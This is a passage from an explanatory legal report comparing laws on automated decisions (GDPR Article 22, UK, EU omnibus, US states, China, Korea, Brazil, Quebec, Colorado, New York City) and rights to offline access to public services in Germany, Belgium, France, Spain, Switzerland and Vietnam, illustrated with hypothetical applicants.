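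In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that UK law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, which allows data to keep flowing freely from the EU to the UK. The finding covers UK data protection law as a whole, so it does not show that the Commission considers the UK's Articles 22A to 22D as protective as the EU's Article 22.

### Certainty, cost and lost protection

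Companies have good reason to complain about legal uncertainty. A lender that automates its refusals today has to guess whether a regulator will accept contractual necessity as a justification. If it guesses wrong, every automatic refusal is unlawful and it risks a large fine. The Commission's clause would largely settle this question, but it would leave unclear when a person's involvement is meaningful and how strongly a lender must rely on a credit agency's score before the agency needs an exception too.

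Business groups wanted more from the Council. More than 30 European and national associations signed a joint appeal on the omnibus and welcomed the delay in June, according to AAVIT. Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. These complaints were about the whole package, and companies have done better on automated decisions than they suggest, since recital 38 gives companies most of what the Commission offered.

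The argument about cost is harder to assess. If companies can automate the first decision and offer human review, they need staff only for the applicants who complain rather than for every applicant, so the saving could be large. But the Commission published its proposal without an impact assessment, an official estimate of costs and effects. Many governments repeatedly objected to this, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). They were especially concerned about the GDPR changes, which could affect fundamental rights.

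Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, has insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation". This is hard to accept for contracts, because an automatic refusal, which can be unlawful under the current rule, would almost always be lawful under the new one, and the customer would get no new right in exchange.

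EDRi calls Article 22 "one of the GDPR's key safeguards" against harmful automated decisions. The practical case for a ban is that a regulator can enforce it on behalf of customers who never learn that software turned them down. Under the British rule, the regulator can act if, say, an insurer fails to provide safeguards or breaks another data protection rule, such as by using inaccurate data, but it can't object just because the insurer could have had a person decide.

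A ban can also backfire by giving companies a reason to have a clerk sign off on the software's decisions and claim that the clerk made them. If regulators don't notice, customers lose the right to human review. Under the British rule, which allows automation with safeguards, companies have less reason to pretend, and their customers at least know that they can ask for a person. A company could still use a clerk to avoid the safeguards, but it would save less by doing so.

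### One insurance refusal under four rules

Ruth's nephew Tom applies for car insurance on an insurer's website. The software refuses him in seconds, partly because it has attributed the previous owner's accident to him. The insurer employs underwriters to assess applications from brokers, so one of them could have handled his. No sensitive data are involved. Drivers need insurance by law, so the refusal is almost certainly serious enough for Article 22.

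| Rule | Does the insurer need an exception? | Does it matter that an underwriter could have decided? | Is the refusal lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Yes | Yes, it undermines contractual necessity | Doubtful |
| Commission text | Yes | No | Almost certainly |
| Council text | Yes | No, under recital 38 | Very probably |
| UK rule | No | No | Yes, with safeguards in place |

Under the current GDPR, the insurer would argue that customers expect an instant answer and that its underwriters could not cope with every online application. A regulator might agree if the insurer receives thousands of applications a day. If it receives sixty, having underwriters review them looks like an effective and less intrusive method, and the refusal is probably unlawful even if Tom never objects.

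A cautious insurer might ask for explicit consent to avoid arguing over whether automation is "necessary". It would then have to offer applicants another route, such as a call to an underwriter, so Tom could opt out in advance. The strict reading of "necessary" therefore gives people who want a human decision more than Article 22 appears to offer, because it pushes companies towards consent, the one exception that requires an alternative.

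Under the Commission's text, the insurer would have little reason to ask for consent, because it could not give Tom a policy without deciding whether to insure him, and it would not matter that underwriters were available. The Council's text should lead to the same result, unless a court gave the article's wording more weight than the recital's. Tom's best argument under the Council's text would be that the insurer used more of his data than an equally effective program would have needed.

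The British insurer has to tell Tom about the decision and give him a way to challenge it, but it doesn't need to discuss whether automating the decision was necessary.

If the refusal was lawful, all four rules let Tom ask for a person to reconsider it. If he explains that the accident was not his, a competent underwriter will probably correct the record and may offer him cover. If he assumes the insurer had its reasons and gives up, he stays uninsured whichever rule applies. Today's rule offers him more than the others only if a regulator investigates the insurer, and even then the insurer wouldn't have to cover him.

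UK and EU law differ less if Tom has diabetes and the software takes it into account. All four rules then require either his explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. A British insurer that relied on public interest would also have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract or that a law required or authorised it. If it relied on the contract, Tom could argue that a human underwriter should have decided. The British reform removed that argument for people whose applications involve no sensitive data.

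## Which other laws let people choose or demand a human decision?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, Ruth usually can't ask for a person to decide until software has refused her. Some governments outside Europe have tried to let people choose a human decision from the start, with modest results. California lets companies offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, and the US federal government withdrew its own opt-out about four months after agencies had to comply with it. Most laws elsewhere offer only human review after the decision, though some of them apply to decisions that Article 22 doesn't cover.

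### California's opt-out and how a company can avoid it

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, required a regulator to write rules on opting out of automated decisions. The regulator adopted them in July 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses software to make a "significant decision" without human involvement, such as whether to give someone a loan, a flat, a college place, a job or medical treatment.

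The business has to tell people about the software by the time it collects their data. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the notice must also explain how the business will decide about people who opt out. To meet this requirement, which the agency added after public comments, a business needs another way to make the decision.

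A business does not have to offer the opt-out, however, if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the software's output, considers any information they send in and has the authority to overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer the opt-out when it uses software solely to judge whether somebody is suited to a job or a course, or solely to allocate work and pay, as long as the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

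Suppose Ruth moves to Los Angeles and applies to a large landlord whose software rejects some applicants automatically. The landlord will presumably offer an appeal rather than the opt-out, because appeals take less staff time. Ruth may not mind, since the software could accept her instantly. But if it rejects her, the landlord may have let the flat to somebody else before the reviewer opens her file. She may also have forgotten that she can appeal, because the agency dropped a draft rule requiring businesses to notify people after an adverse decision.

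The agency's November 2024 draft went much further. It covered software that substantially helped a person to decide, as well as profiling for targeted advertising, and its list of decisions included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods. The final rules leave all of these out. The agency said it wanted to make compliance simpler for businesses "at this time" and bring California closer to other jurisdictions. A landlord can now stay outside the rules by having an employee decide, as long as the employee knows how to interpret the score, has the authority to depart from it and looks at the other relevant information. The agency made the rules stricter on fraud by deleting a draft exception for fraud prevention, partly because businesses could offer an appeal instead.

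Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the privacy law behind the rules limits them further. The law applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so a Californian housing agency like Ruth's would not have to follow it. It also exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which probably excludes most bank loan applications, and most medical records. Renters may be the clearest beneficiaries of the rules.

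### Opt-outs in other US states

About twenty other US states have general privacy laws. Most of these, starting with Virginia's in 2023, let people opt out of profiling that a company uses for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Utah and Iowa left this right out of their laws.

The typical state opt-out is stronger than California's in one respect, because a company can't offer an appeal instead. But it covers few of the decisions people worry about most. The statutes usually exclude people acting as employees or job applicants, and many exempt banks, insurers and hospitals. A Virginian can't use the opt-out to have a person decide on her bank loan, for example. Most of the statutes also don't expressly require a human decision after someone opts out of profiling.

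The regulations under Colorado's 2021 privacy law let a company refuse a request to opt out of profiling if a person meaningfully considers the data or the software's output and can change the result. Since July 2025, Minnesotans have also had the right to question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different decision. If the company used inaccurate data, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

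### The right to refuse in China and South Korea

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is perhaps the most broadly worded of these provisions. When an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, the person may demand an explanation and refuse to let the organisation decide solely by automated means. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts, consent or authorising laws. It also requires companies that target people with automated marketing to offer an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.

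The Chinese article is much less specific. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should take over after a refusal. It also leaves open whether people can refuse before the decision or only afterwards. A loan applicant who refuses an automated decision might get a careful review from a loan officer or might wait indefinitely. If the lender rejects her request, she can sue it.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has included a similar right, in Article 37-2, since March 2024. A person can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a person process the case again, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The right therefore works more like human review than like a tick-box on an application form, but it is stronger than review under Article 22 of the GDPR, where the reviewer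 can leave the original decision in place.

The Korean exceptions remove much of this advantage. A person can't refuse if the organisation relied on her consent, a contract with her or a legal obligation, although she can still ask for an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR has similar exceptions, but it still guarantees human intervention in cases of contract and consent. Article 37-2 also doesn't apply to automated decisions that public authorities make under the country's general law on administration. If Ruth's agency were Korean, she would have to use the ordinary appeal against an official decision.

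### The opt-out that US agencies had for four months

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. The last of its five principles, on human alternatives, begins "You should be able to opt out, where appropriate". The Blueprint also recommends access to a person who can quickly consider and fix problems, and a fallback when a system fails. Its examples mix the two claims that Ruth's case raises, one for a human decision and one for a non-digital option. In one example, a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people, who had wages withheld with no chance of a human review. In another, Colorado made unemployment claimants verify their identity with a smartphone, and people without one, who could have used a paper form, lost access to benefits.

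The Blueprint had no legal force. In March 2024 the White House budget office turned part of it into memo M-24-10, an instruction to federal agencies. By 1 December 2024, agencies that used AI in ways that affected people's rights had to let individuals "conveniently opt-out" in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. The opt-out had to be prominent and accessible. A separate requirement covered human consideration for people who wanted to contest a decision afterwards.

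Under the memo's exceptions, agencies did not have to offer the opt-out for AI they used solely to detect fraud, so a claimant like Ruth might not have been able to opt out of fraud scoring. Agencies could also waive the opt-out if it would cause undue hardship, or if they could show that the human alternative would be less fair, for example because human decisions disadvantaged a protected group. The second waiver is unusual because most laws on automated decisions are written as if the human route is at least as safe as the automated one, whereas M-24-10 made agencies compare them.

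In April 2025, under a new administration, the budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memo dropped the opt-out but kept human review. People affected by "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put this in place, and they can use an existing appeals process, so some will have needed to change little. Neither memo gave individuals a right they could enforce in court.

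### Review after the decision in newer EU laws

Since adopting the GDPR, the EU has passed three laws on particular kinds of decision. None lets people opt out in advance, but each applies to decisions made partly by a human, which Article 22 may not cover.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, the applicant can obtain human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express a view and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell rejected applicants about these rights. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000.

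Under the directive, Ruth can demand a review of the decision on her €1,500 loan if the bank's assessment "involves" automated processing, such as a credit score. Article 22 gives her no such right if a conscientious clerk made the decision, even if the clerk misread her payslips. The bank therefore gains little by having a clerk confirm the software's decision. Ruth would also keep her right to a review if the data omnibus weakened Article 22. But the directive doesn't let her opt out of the software's initial assessment.

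The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account or does equivalent harm. Workers don't have to invoke this rule, and they can't waive it by accepting the app's terms.

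For other significant decisions that an automated system takes or supports, such as refusing a payment, the worker is entitled to an explanation and can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The drivers who sued Uber had to persuade an appeal court that the company's staff reviews were only symbolic. Under the new directive, the company might still claim that an employee had taken the decision, but workers have more grounds to dispute it. The directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects those staff from dismissal for doing so, which matters because reviewers who fear for their jobs are less likely to help a suspended driver.

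Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, which some summaries confuse with a right to a human decision. When an organisation bases a significant decision on a "high-risk" AI system, a person who thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, so the article would cover Ruth's agency if its software counted as AI. Kela's fixed legal rules probably would not count as AI. The only insurance on the list is life and health insurance, so it doesn't include the car insurance of Ruth's nephew Tom.

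The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it probably has applied since then. The AI omnibus, which came into force on 27 July according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), postponed the main duties for systems on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027, but those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until the postponed duties take effect, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in the same chapter as those duties. Even if the bank is wrong, its customers may not know to ask for an explanation, because the omnibus also postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved.

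### A second look in Brazil and Quebec

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, in force since September 2020, lets people request a review of decisions made solely by software that affect their interests, including decisions on credit. It doesn't require a person to carry out the review. The version Congress passed in 2018 did, but President Michel Temer removed the requirement by decree that December. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change.

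A Brazilian bank can therefore answer a request for review by running the application through software again. If Ruth's payroll records now show her new hours, a second run may give the right answer within seconds. But if the problem is something the software doesn't consider, such as a benefit she is about to receive, the second run will make the same mistake.

Quebec's privacy law gives a human employee a clearer role. Since September 2023, a company that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person affected no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must give the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put her observations to a member of staff "in a position to review the decision". Public bodies have similar duties. The decision doesn't have to be significant, so the rule covers a refused small refund as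 well as a refused mortgage. The law doesn't expressly oblige the employee to reconsider the decision, but in a well-run company, hearing the observations with the power to change the result should amount to reconsidering it.

### Colorado's review, "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions in 2024, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

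Colorado's new law covers some decisions that California's rules exclude because a person is involved. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. If a landlord has a manager who properly reads every file alongside the software's score, Colorado's law applies in Denver, but California's rules don't apply in Los Angeles.

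The Denver landlord must display a notice that it uses such software. If it rejects Ruth, it must send her, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it, with instructions for finding out more. She can correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", which the act defines more exactly than most laws do. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training for the task and enough information to understand the software's output. The reviewer must also look at the relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

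But the landlord only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law would have required human review on appeal where technically feasible, which is harder to avoid because almost any company can ask an employee to read a file. A landlord with thousands of applicants and two managers could now say that reviews cost too much. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes the right to request a review without mentioning the "commercially reasonable" condition. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and a strict definition of that condition could preserve much of the right to a review.

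Several exemptions narrow the law further. Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate insurance rules have no further duties for their insurance decisions. Most healthcare organisations are exempt except as employers. The definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so an agency like Ruth's could argue that the law doesn't cover its fraud score. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the organisations most likely to use automated decisions are exempt.

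EPIC also objects that individuals can't sue to enforce the new rights. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in its first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. One part-time official can write rules and answer some complaints, but probably can't check how landlords across the state review their rejections. Applicants can still sue under existing laws, such as anti-discrimination laws.

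### New York's notices and the employers who didn't post them

Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for race and gender bias and publish the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

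The law requires the notice to let candidates request another selection process or an accommodation, but under the city's implementing rules, employers don't have to provide another process. An employer can therefore refuse a candidate's request to have a recruiter read her CV.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no notice may use no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters make the final decision, or may be ignoring the law. A job applicant can't tell which from the employer's website.

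*New Research*, a summary by the US organisation Consumer Reports, gives similar rates for a smaller group of 267 employers and notes that most of the published audits looked favourable. The researchers suspected that employers with worse results withheld them. A company's lawyers might advise that ignoring the law is safer than publishing evidence of bias that a rejected candidate could use in court.

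The city did little to change this calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The audit criticised how the city handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. Colorado and California face the same difficulty in 2027. Both let a company avoid some or all of its duties based on its own judgement of how much the software mattered, and an applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether that judgement was right.

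### The laws side by side

The table starts with rights that people can use before the decision or to refuse it, followed by rights to review or explanation.

| Law | Decisions covered | Right | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | Advance opt-out | Firm offers a human appeal; some hiring, admissions, work and pay decisions; bank and medical data | January 2027 |
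| Other US state privacy laws | Profiling for significant decisions | Advance opt-out | Job applicants and employees; often banks and hospitals | 2023 onwards |
| China, Article 24 | Solely automated, major effect | Refusal and explanation | None in the article | November 2021 |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Fully automated, significant effect | Refusal, leading to cancellation or human reprocessing | Consent, contract, legal obligation; public authorities' administrative decisions | March 2024 |
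| EU Platform Work Directive | Automated or software-supported decisions about platform workers | Human must decide on suspension or termination; review of other significant decisions | Work outside digital platforms | December 2026 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments involving automation | Explanation and human review | Mortgages; most loans above €100,000 | November 2026 |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies | Human review and appeal | "When appropriate"; agency waivers | April 2026 |
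| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions that software materially influences | Human review | Not commercially reasonable; most insurance and healthcare; fraud prevention | January 2027 |
| Quebec | Exclusively automated | Reasons; observations to staff who can review | No significance threshold | September 2023 |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated, affecting interests | Review, not necessarily by a human | Trade secrets limit the information given | September 2020 |
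| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on high-risk AI | Explanation only | Uses not on the high-risk list | August 2026, disputable until December 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | Notice; may request another process | Employer may refuse the request | July 2023 |

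## Must governments keep an offline route open?

The laws on automated decisions would not have got Ruth a paper form, and Dao found no binding EU law that obliges public authorities to keep an offline route. In 2021 the European Commission promised that public services "will always be accessible in person", but this was a policy statement, not enforceable in court. Whether Ruth can insist on being served at a counter therefore depends on national and regional law.

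Some of these laws require people to go online unless they can't. Others require the authority to keep an offline route that anyone may use without giving a reason. An exemption might help Ruth, whose phone is too old for the app, but it would not help her colleague Ines, who owns a new smartphone and doesn't want her payslips on it.

### Schleswig-Holstein's guarantee

In 2014 the parliament of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, added Article 14 to the state constitution. The article requires the state to offer access to its authorities and courts in person, in writing and electronically. It continues, as translated in EDRi's *German petition calls for a fundamental right*, "No one may be disadvantaged as a result of the method of access." The German digital rights group Digitalcourage, in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung*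 (2026), calls this the only explicit clause of its kind in German constitutional law.

The wording covers everyone, so Ines would have as good a claim to a paper form as Ruth. But it would not entitle either of them to a human decision, and it applies only within the state's own powers, so it does not bind federal agencies.

It is less clear what either of them could do if an office turned her away. Digitalcourage reads the clause as an individual right. The state's politicians describe Article 14 as a state objective, meaning that it directs lawmakers and officials but people generally can't sue on it alone. Schleswig-Holstein's constitutional court doesn't hear complaints from individuals, so Ruth would have to raise the clause in an administrative court and hope the judges agreed with Digitalcourage.

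She may soon lose the clause. In October 2025 four party groups, which together hold far more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, proposed a new Article 14. Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verfassung des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2025) would have the state ensure "digital participation" in access to its authorities without disadvantaging anybody. It would remove the promise of access in person and in writing.

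The sponsors argue that the state has built the electronic access it lacked in 2014, and that offices and courts can cope with growing volumes of data only if it becomes the main route. They say the state would still have to help people who would otherwise have used an analogue route, for instance by having an official write down an application, as courts already do. They accept that people who have to use the analogue route must not suffer for it. That should protect Ruth, but Ines doesn't have to use the analogue route.

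The amendment was still pending in June 2026, when Digitalcourage urged the Landtag to reject it.

### From a choice to an exemption

The new wording would allow a separate government bill under which, from 1 January 2028, every adult living in Schleswig-Holstein would have to open a digital account with the administration and use it for anything that begins with an application. Digitalcourage points out that an authority could then refuse a benefit just because someone had applied on paper, which the present Article 14 forbids.

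The bill exempts people who have a disability, have no access to an internet-capable device, face a language barrier or live in a home without a minimum broadband connection. Officials could also exempt others in exceptional circumstances. Ruth might not qualify. Her phone can't run the housing app, but it may well open a web page, and according to the bill's explanatory notes, people would be expected to prove that going online is impossible or unreasonable for them. The bill doesn't specify what would count as proof or who would judge it.

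The list also omits people who have a device but struggle to use it, who probably outnumber those without one. In Belgium, where researchers have measured this, 5% of people aged 16 to 74 did not use the internet in 2023 and another 35% had weak digital skills. A submission to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag put the share of people in the state without internet access at about 8% in 2023. If weak digital skills are similarly common there, an exemption for people without a device would miss most of those who need help.

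For the others, the bill would require authorities to provide staff who help them use the online services in justified cases. Digitalcourage objects that in a large rural state the nearest assistant could be far away, and suggests that assistants should also take applications by phone or letter and type them in. The bill sets no penalty for ignoring the duty to open an account, and its explanatory notes say the design of the services will create enough pressure without one. Digitalcourage replies that an office can punish people by leaving their letters until last.

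D64 (2026), a German digital policy association, welcomes digital-only as a legal principle because it has long wanted an administration that works faster and spares people effort. It also praises the duty to assist. The case for digital files inside the administration is strong, and Digitalcourage has little objection to them. But an office can work entirely on screens and still accept a handwritten form, as long as somebody types it in. Refusing the form saves the time spent typing, but the employee who would have typed it in might well be the one who has to assist the applicant instead.

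The SSW, the party of the state's Danish and Frisian minorities, co-sponsored the amendment but has doubts about the account. In *Bei der Digitalisierung müssen alle mitgenommen werden*, it said that nobody must be disadvantaged, and that talk of requiring people to use only a digital account had a different tone. Welfare associations still had questions in September, mainly about how easy the account would be to use, according to ntv's *Digitales Bürgerkonto ab 2028* (2026).

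In Denmark, a digital mailbox has been compulsory for residents aged 15 or over since November 2014. Public authorities send their letters there, including decisions with deadlines, and a letter legally counts as delivered once it is available in the mailbox, whether or not anyone opens it. Residents could apply to their municipality to receive paper letters instead, on grounds such as disability, language difficulties or having no computer with internet at home. The 2014 rules gave no exemption to people who simply preferred paper.

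An authority can also keep the offline route and charge for it. In December 2026 Hamburg's finance senator presented new fees under which registering a change of address offline will cost €40 more. The opinion piece *Analoge Ummeldung in Hamburg wird teurer* (Kutter, 2026) describes this as an attempt to educate the public and reports that the senator wants people to overcome their inner laziness. Ines might pay or switch to the online service, and the fee is presumably meant to make her switch. For Ruth, €40 is a lot to pay for not owning a newer phone. Such a surcharge would be hard to defend under Schleswig-Holstein's present constitution because it penalises people for how they approach the authority. Under the proposed wording, the state could argue that anyone able to go online had chosen to pay.

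### What people have won through equality law

Where no legal provision guarantees a choice between online and offline services, people have mostly relied on equality law. Under that law, a rule can discriminate by treating everyone the same when some people are in a very different position.

Belgium's Constitutional Court applied this idea to the *Moniteur belge*, the official journal in which the state publishes its laws. At the end of 2002 parliament replaced the paper edition with a far cheaper website and kept only three paper copies. The court annulled the change in June 2004 (Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck, *Human rights and digital divide*). The judges accepted parliament's aim but found that many people would lose effective access to the law, which until then had required only the ability to read.

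Although the challengers won their case, the court left the website-only arrangement in force until the end of July 2005 so that parliament could fix it. Parliament added support, including a free telephone helpdesk, but did not bring back the paper edition of the journal. In 2007 the court accepted the added support as sufficient.

Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, has followed the same reasoning. When the Walloon government wanted cat owners to register their animals in an online database, the Council recommended a paper procedure or at least specific help. It also wanted support for people who can't take part in court hearings by video, including those who run one-person companies. These opinions don't bind the legislature. Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck both work for the section that writes them, so they may rate its influence generously. They say they know of no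 court that has applied Belgium's anti-discrimination statutes to digital exclusion.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled similarly on 3 June 2022, after lawyers' and migrants' organisations challenged a 2021 decree that let the interior ministry require foreigners to apply online for certain residence permits. The court held that the government may make an online procedure compulsory, so there is no general right to apply on paper. But the government must preserve people's normal access to the service and the effective exercise of their rights, taking account of how complicated the procedure is and who has to use it.

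For residence permits, this meant that the state had to help applicants who lacked a device or struggled with the website, and to offer another way to apply if they still could not apply online because of the website's design or the way it worked. The court annulled the decree because it lacked this alternative, and in March 2023 the government added one, an appointment at an office. Applicants can use the appointment only after trying the website and the help. Ines would not qualify, because the website works for her.

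A British tax tribunal reached a comparable result in 2013 under the European Convention on Human Rights. The UK had made nearly all businesses file their VAT returns online. The tribunal found that this breached the rights of business owners who couldn't comply because of their age, a disability or a remote address, and the tax authority later allowed such people to file by other means. The rules already exempted members of religious societies whose beliefs forbid computers, a rare example of a law that exempts people who object to a technology as well as people who can't use it. Ines's dislike of having her payslips on her phone would not have qualified for that exemption.

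Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025), in *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, think existing European rights are strong enough to protect people who choose to stay offline. They rely mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and, through the case law, personal autonomy. If Article 8 applies, a government that offered a service only online would have to show that it couldn't achieve its aims in a less intrusive way, such as by keeping an offline option.

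But Article 8 doesn't protect every preference, as Kużelewska and colleagues acknowledge. In 1986 the European Commission of Human Rights found that it gave no right to refuse to buy a school uniform. A court might well see Ines's objection as closer to that case than to the cases about assisted suicide and police DNA records from which Kużelewska and colleagues draw the principle of autonomy. They also cite a 2023 resolution in which the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called on states to keep non-digital access wherever equality requires it. The Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, and because this one, too, is based on equality, it helps Ruth more than Ines.

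### How Brussels kept its counters

Brussels went further than equality law requires, largely because campaigners pressed for it. The first draft of its ordinance on digital public services provided for no counter, phone line or postal route, according to a member of the regional parliament in a January 2024 debate recorded by the Belgian literacy organisation Lire et Écrire (2024). By the time the Council of State examined the draft in August 2023, it required authorities to deal with people by post and to offer either a physical reception or a telephone service, as they chose.

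The Council found the ordinance inadequate, partly because of a 2021 constitutional article that gives people with disabilities a right to full inclusion. It said the ordinance had to offer a real alternative and itself set the essentials, such as the cost, opening hours, distance and minimum quality of the service. It also remarked that a telephone service "by definition requires access to a telephone".

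The final text, adopted in early 2024, requires authorities to keep a physical reception, a telephone service and post. Anyone may use them, whatever their reasons. Twenty-four associations and trade unions nevertheless went to the Constitutional Court that August, according to Lire et Écrire's *Vers l'annulation de l'ordonnance Bruxelles Numérique*. The judgment, Cour constitutionnelle (2025), shows that they challenged only two sentences and one paragraph of Article 13. They regarded these as flaws in the guarantee.

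On 25 September 2025 the court dismissed the challenge, holding that the ordinance is valid as long as authorities maintain the three non-digital routes or an equivalent guarantee (Cour constitutionnelle, press release, *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise*, 2025). Lire et Écrire (2025) celebrated the ruling as confirmation that Brussels authorities may not go entirely digital, and as an interpretation that binds everyone.

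The campaigners probably won what mattered most to them. A Brussels resident whose commune stopped accepting letters and closed its counter could cite the judgment in court. But the meaning of "equivalent" is still open to some argument. An authority that wanted to replace its counter with a weekly visit from a mobile office could say that this serves people just as well, and a court would have to decide. Wallonia adopted a similar decree in November 2024, which the campaigners believe avoids the flaws of the Brussels text.

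### Spain's free choice and Switzerland's "offline life"

Article 14 of Spain's general law on administrative procedure, Law 39/2015, lets individuals choose whether to deal with public authorities electronically. They don't have to give a reason, and they may change their choice at any time. Companies must use the electronic route, as must members of regulated professions, such as lawyers, in their professional dealings. The government may also require particular groups of individuals to use it, provided that they are shown to have the means to do so.

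Spain's tax ministry required everyone to file income tax returns electronically. An association of tax advisers sued, and in July 2023 the Supreme Court struck the requirement down. It held that taxpayers had a right to deal with the tax authority electronically, and that the ministry couldn't make this a duty for all of them without identifying who had the means. That December the government changed the income tax law so that the ministry could require electronic filing if it gave personal help to people who needed it. Spain has therefore moved from letting taxpayers choose how to file towards requiring electronic filing with support, as Schleswig-Holstein plans to do for applications generally. Individuals can still choose whether to use electronic channels in most of their other dealings with the state.

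Voters in two Swiss cantons have approved broader but vaguer rights. In June 2023, about 94% of those voting in Geneva backed a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life, protection against misuse of personal data, online security and a right to be forgotten. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024 with about 91% in favour. Both clauses protect everyone, so they follow the choice model, but neither specifies a counter, a form or a deadline. If a Geneva office went digital-only, a resident could invoke the clause in court, and judges would have to decide what the right to an offline life requires of that office.

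The huge majorities provide little evidence on that question, because people voted on a package that also promised to protect their data. In Zurich, the Pirate Party has campaigned for a version that includes both claims in Ruth's case, the right not to be judged by a machine and the right to an offline life. In late 2024, EDRi expected Zurich's voters to vote on it within a few years.

### When the counter needs an account too

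Vietnam's government has kept its service counters but still made a device compulsory. Dao reports that since July 2025 officials have had to check a person's account in VNeID, the national digital identity system, even when the person hands in papers at an office. Hanoi has gone further and, since October 2025, has accepted applications for 25 common services only online, though its service centres have scanners and staff for people who bring documents. In rural areas, groups of volunteers, many of them young, help villagers use the websites.

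Ruth would get human contact in Hanoi, possibly a lot of it, but not an offline route. Around 30% of Vietnamese citizens struggle to use the app or the national portal on their own, and no Vietnamese law entitles them to an alternative.

Dao proposes a right to choose whether to apply in person, on paper, by phone or with assistance. Offline applications would be handled as quickly as online ones and have the same legal effect. He suggests putting the right in either the law on older people or the law on electronic transactions. A right limited to older people would leave out, for example, a 45-year-old kitchen worker with an old phone.

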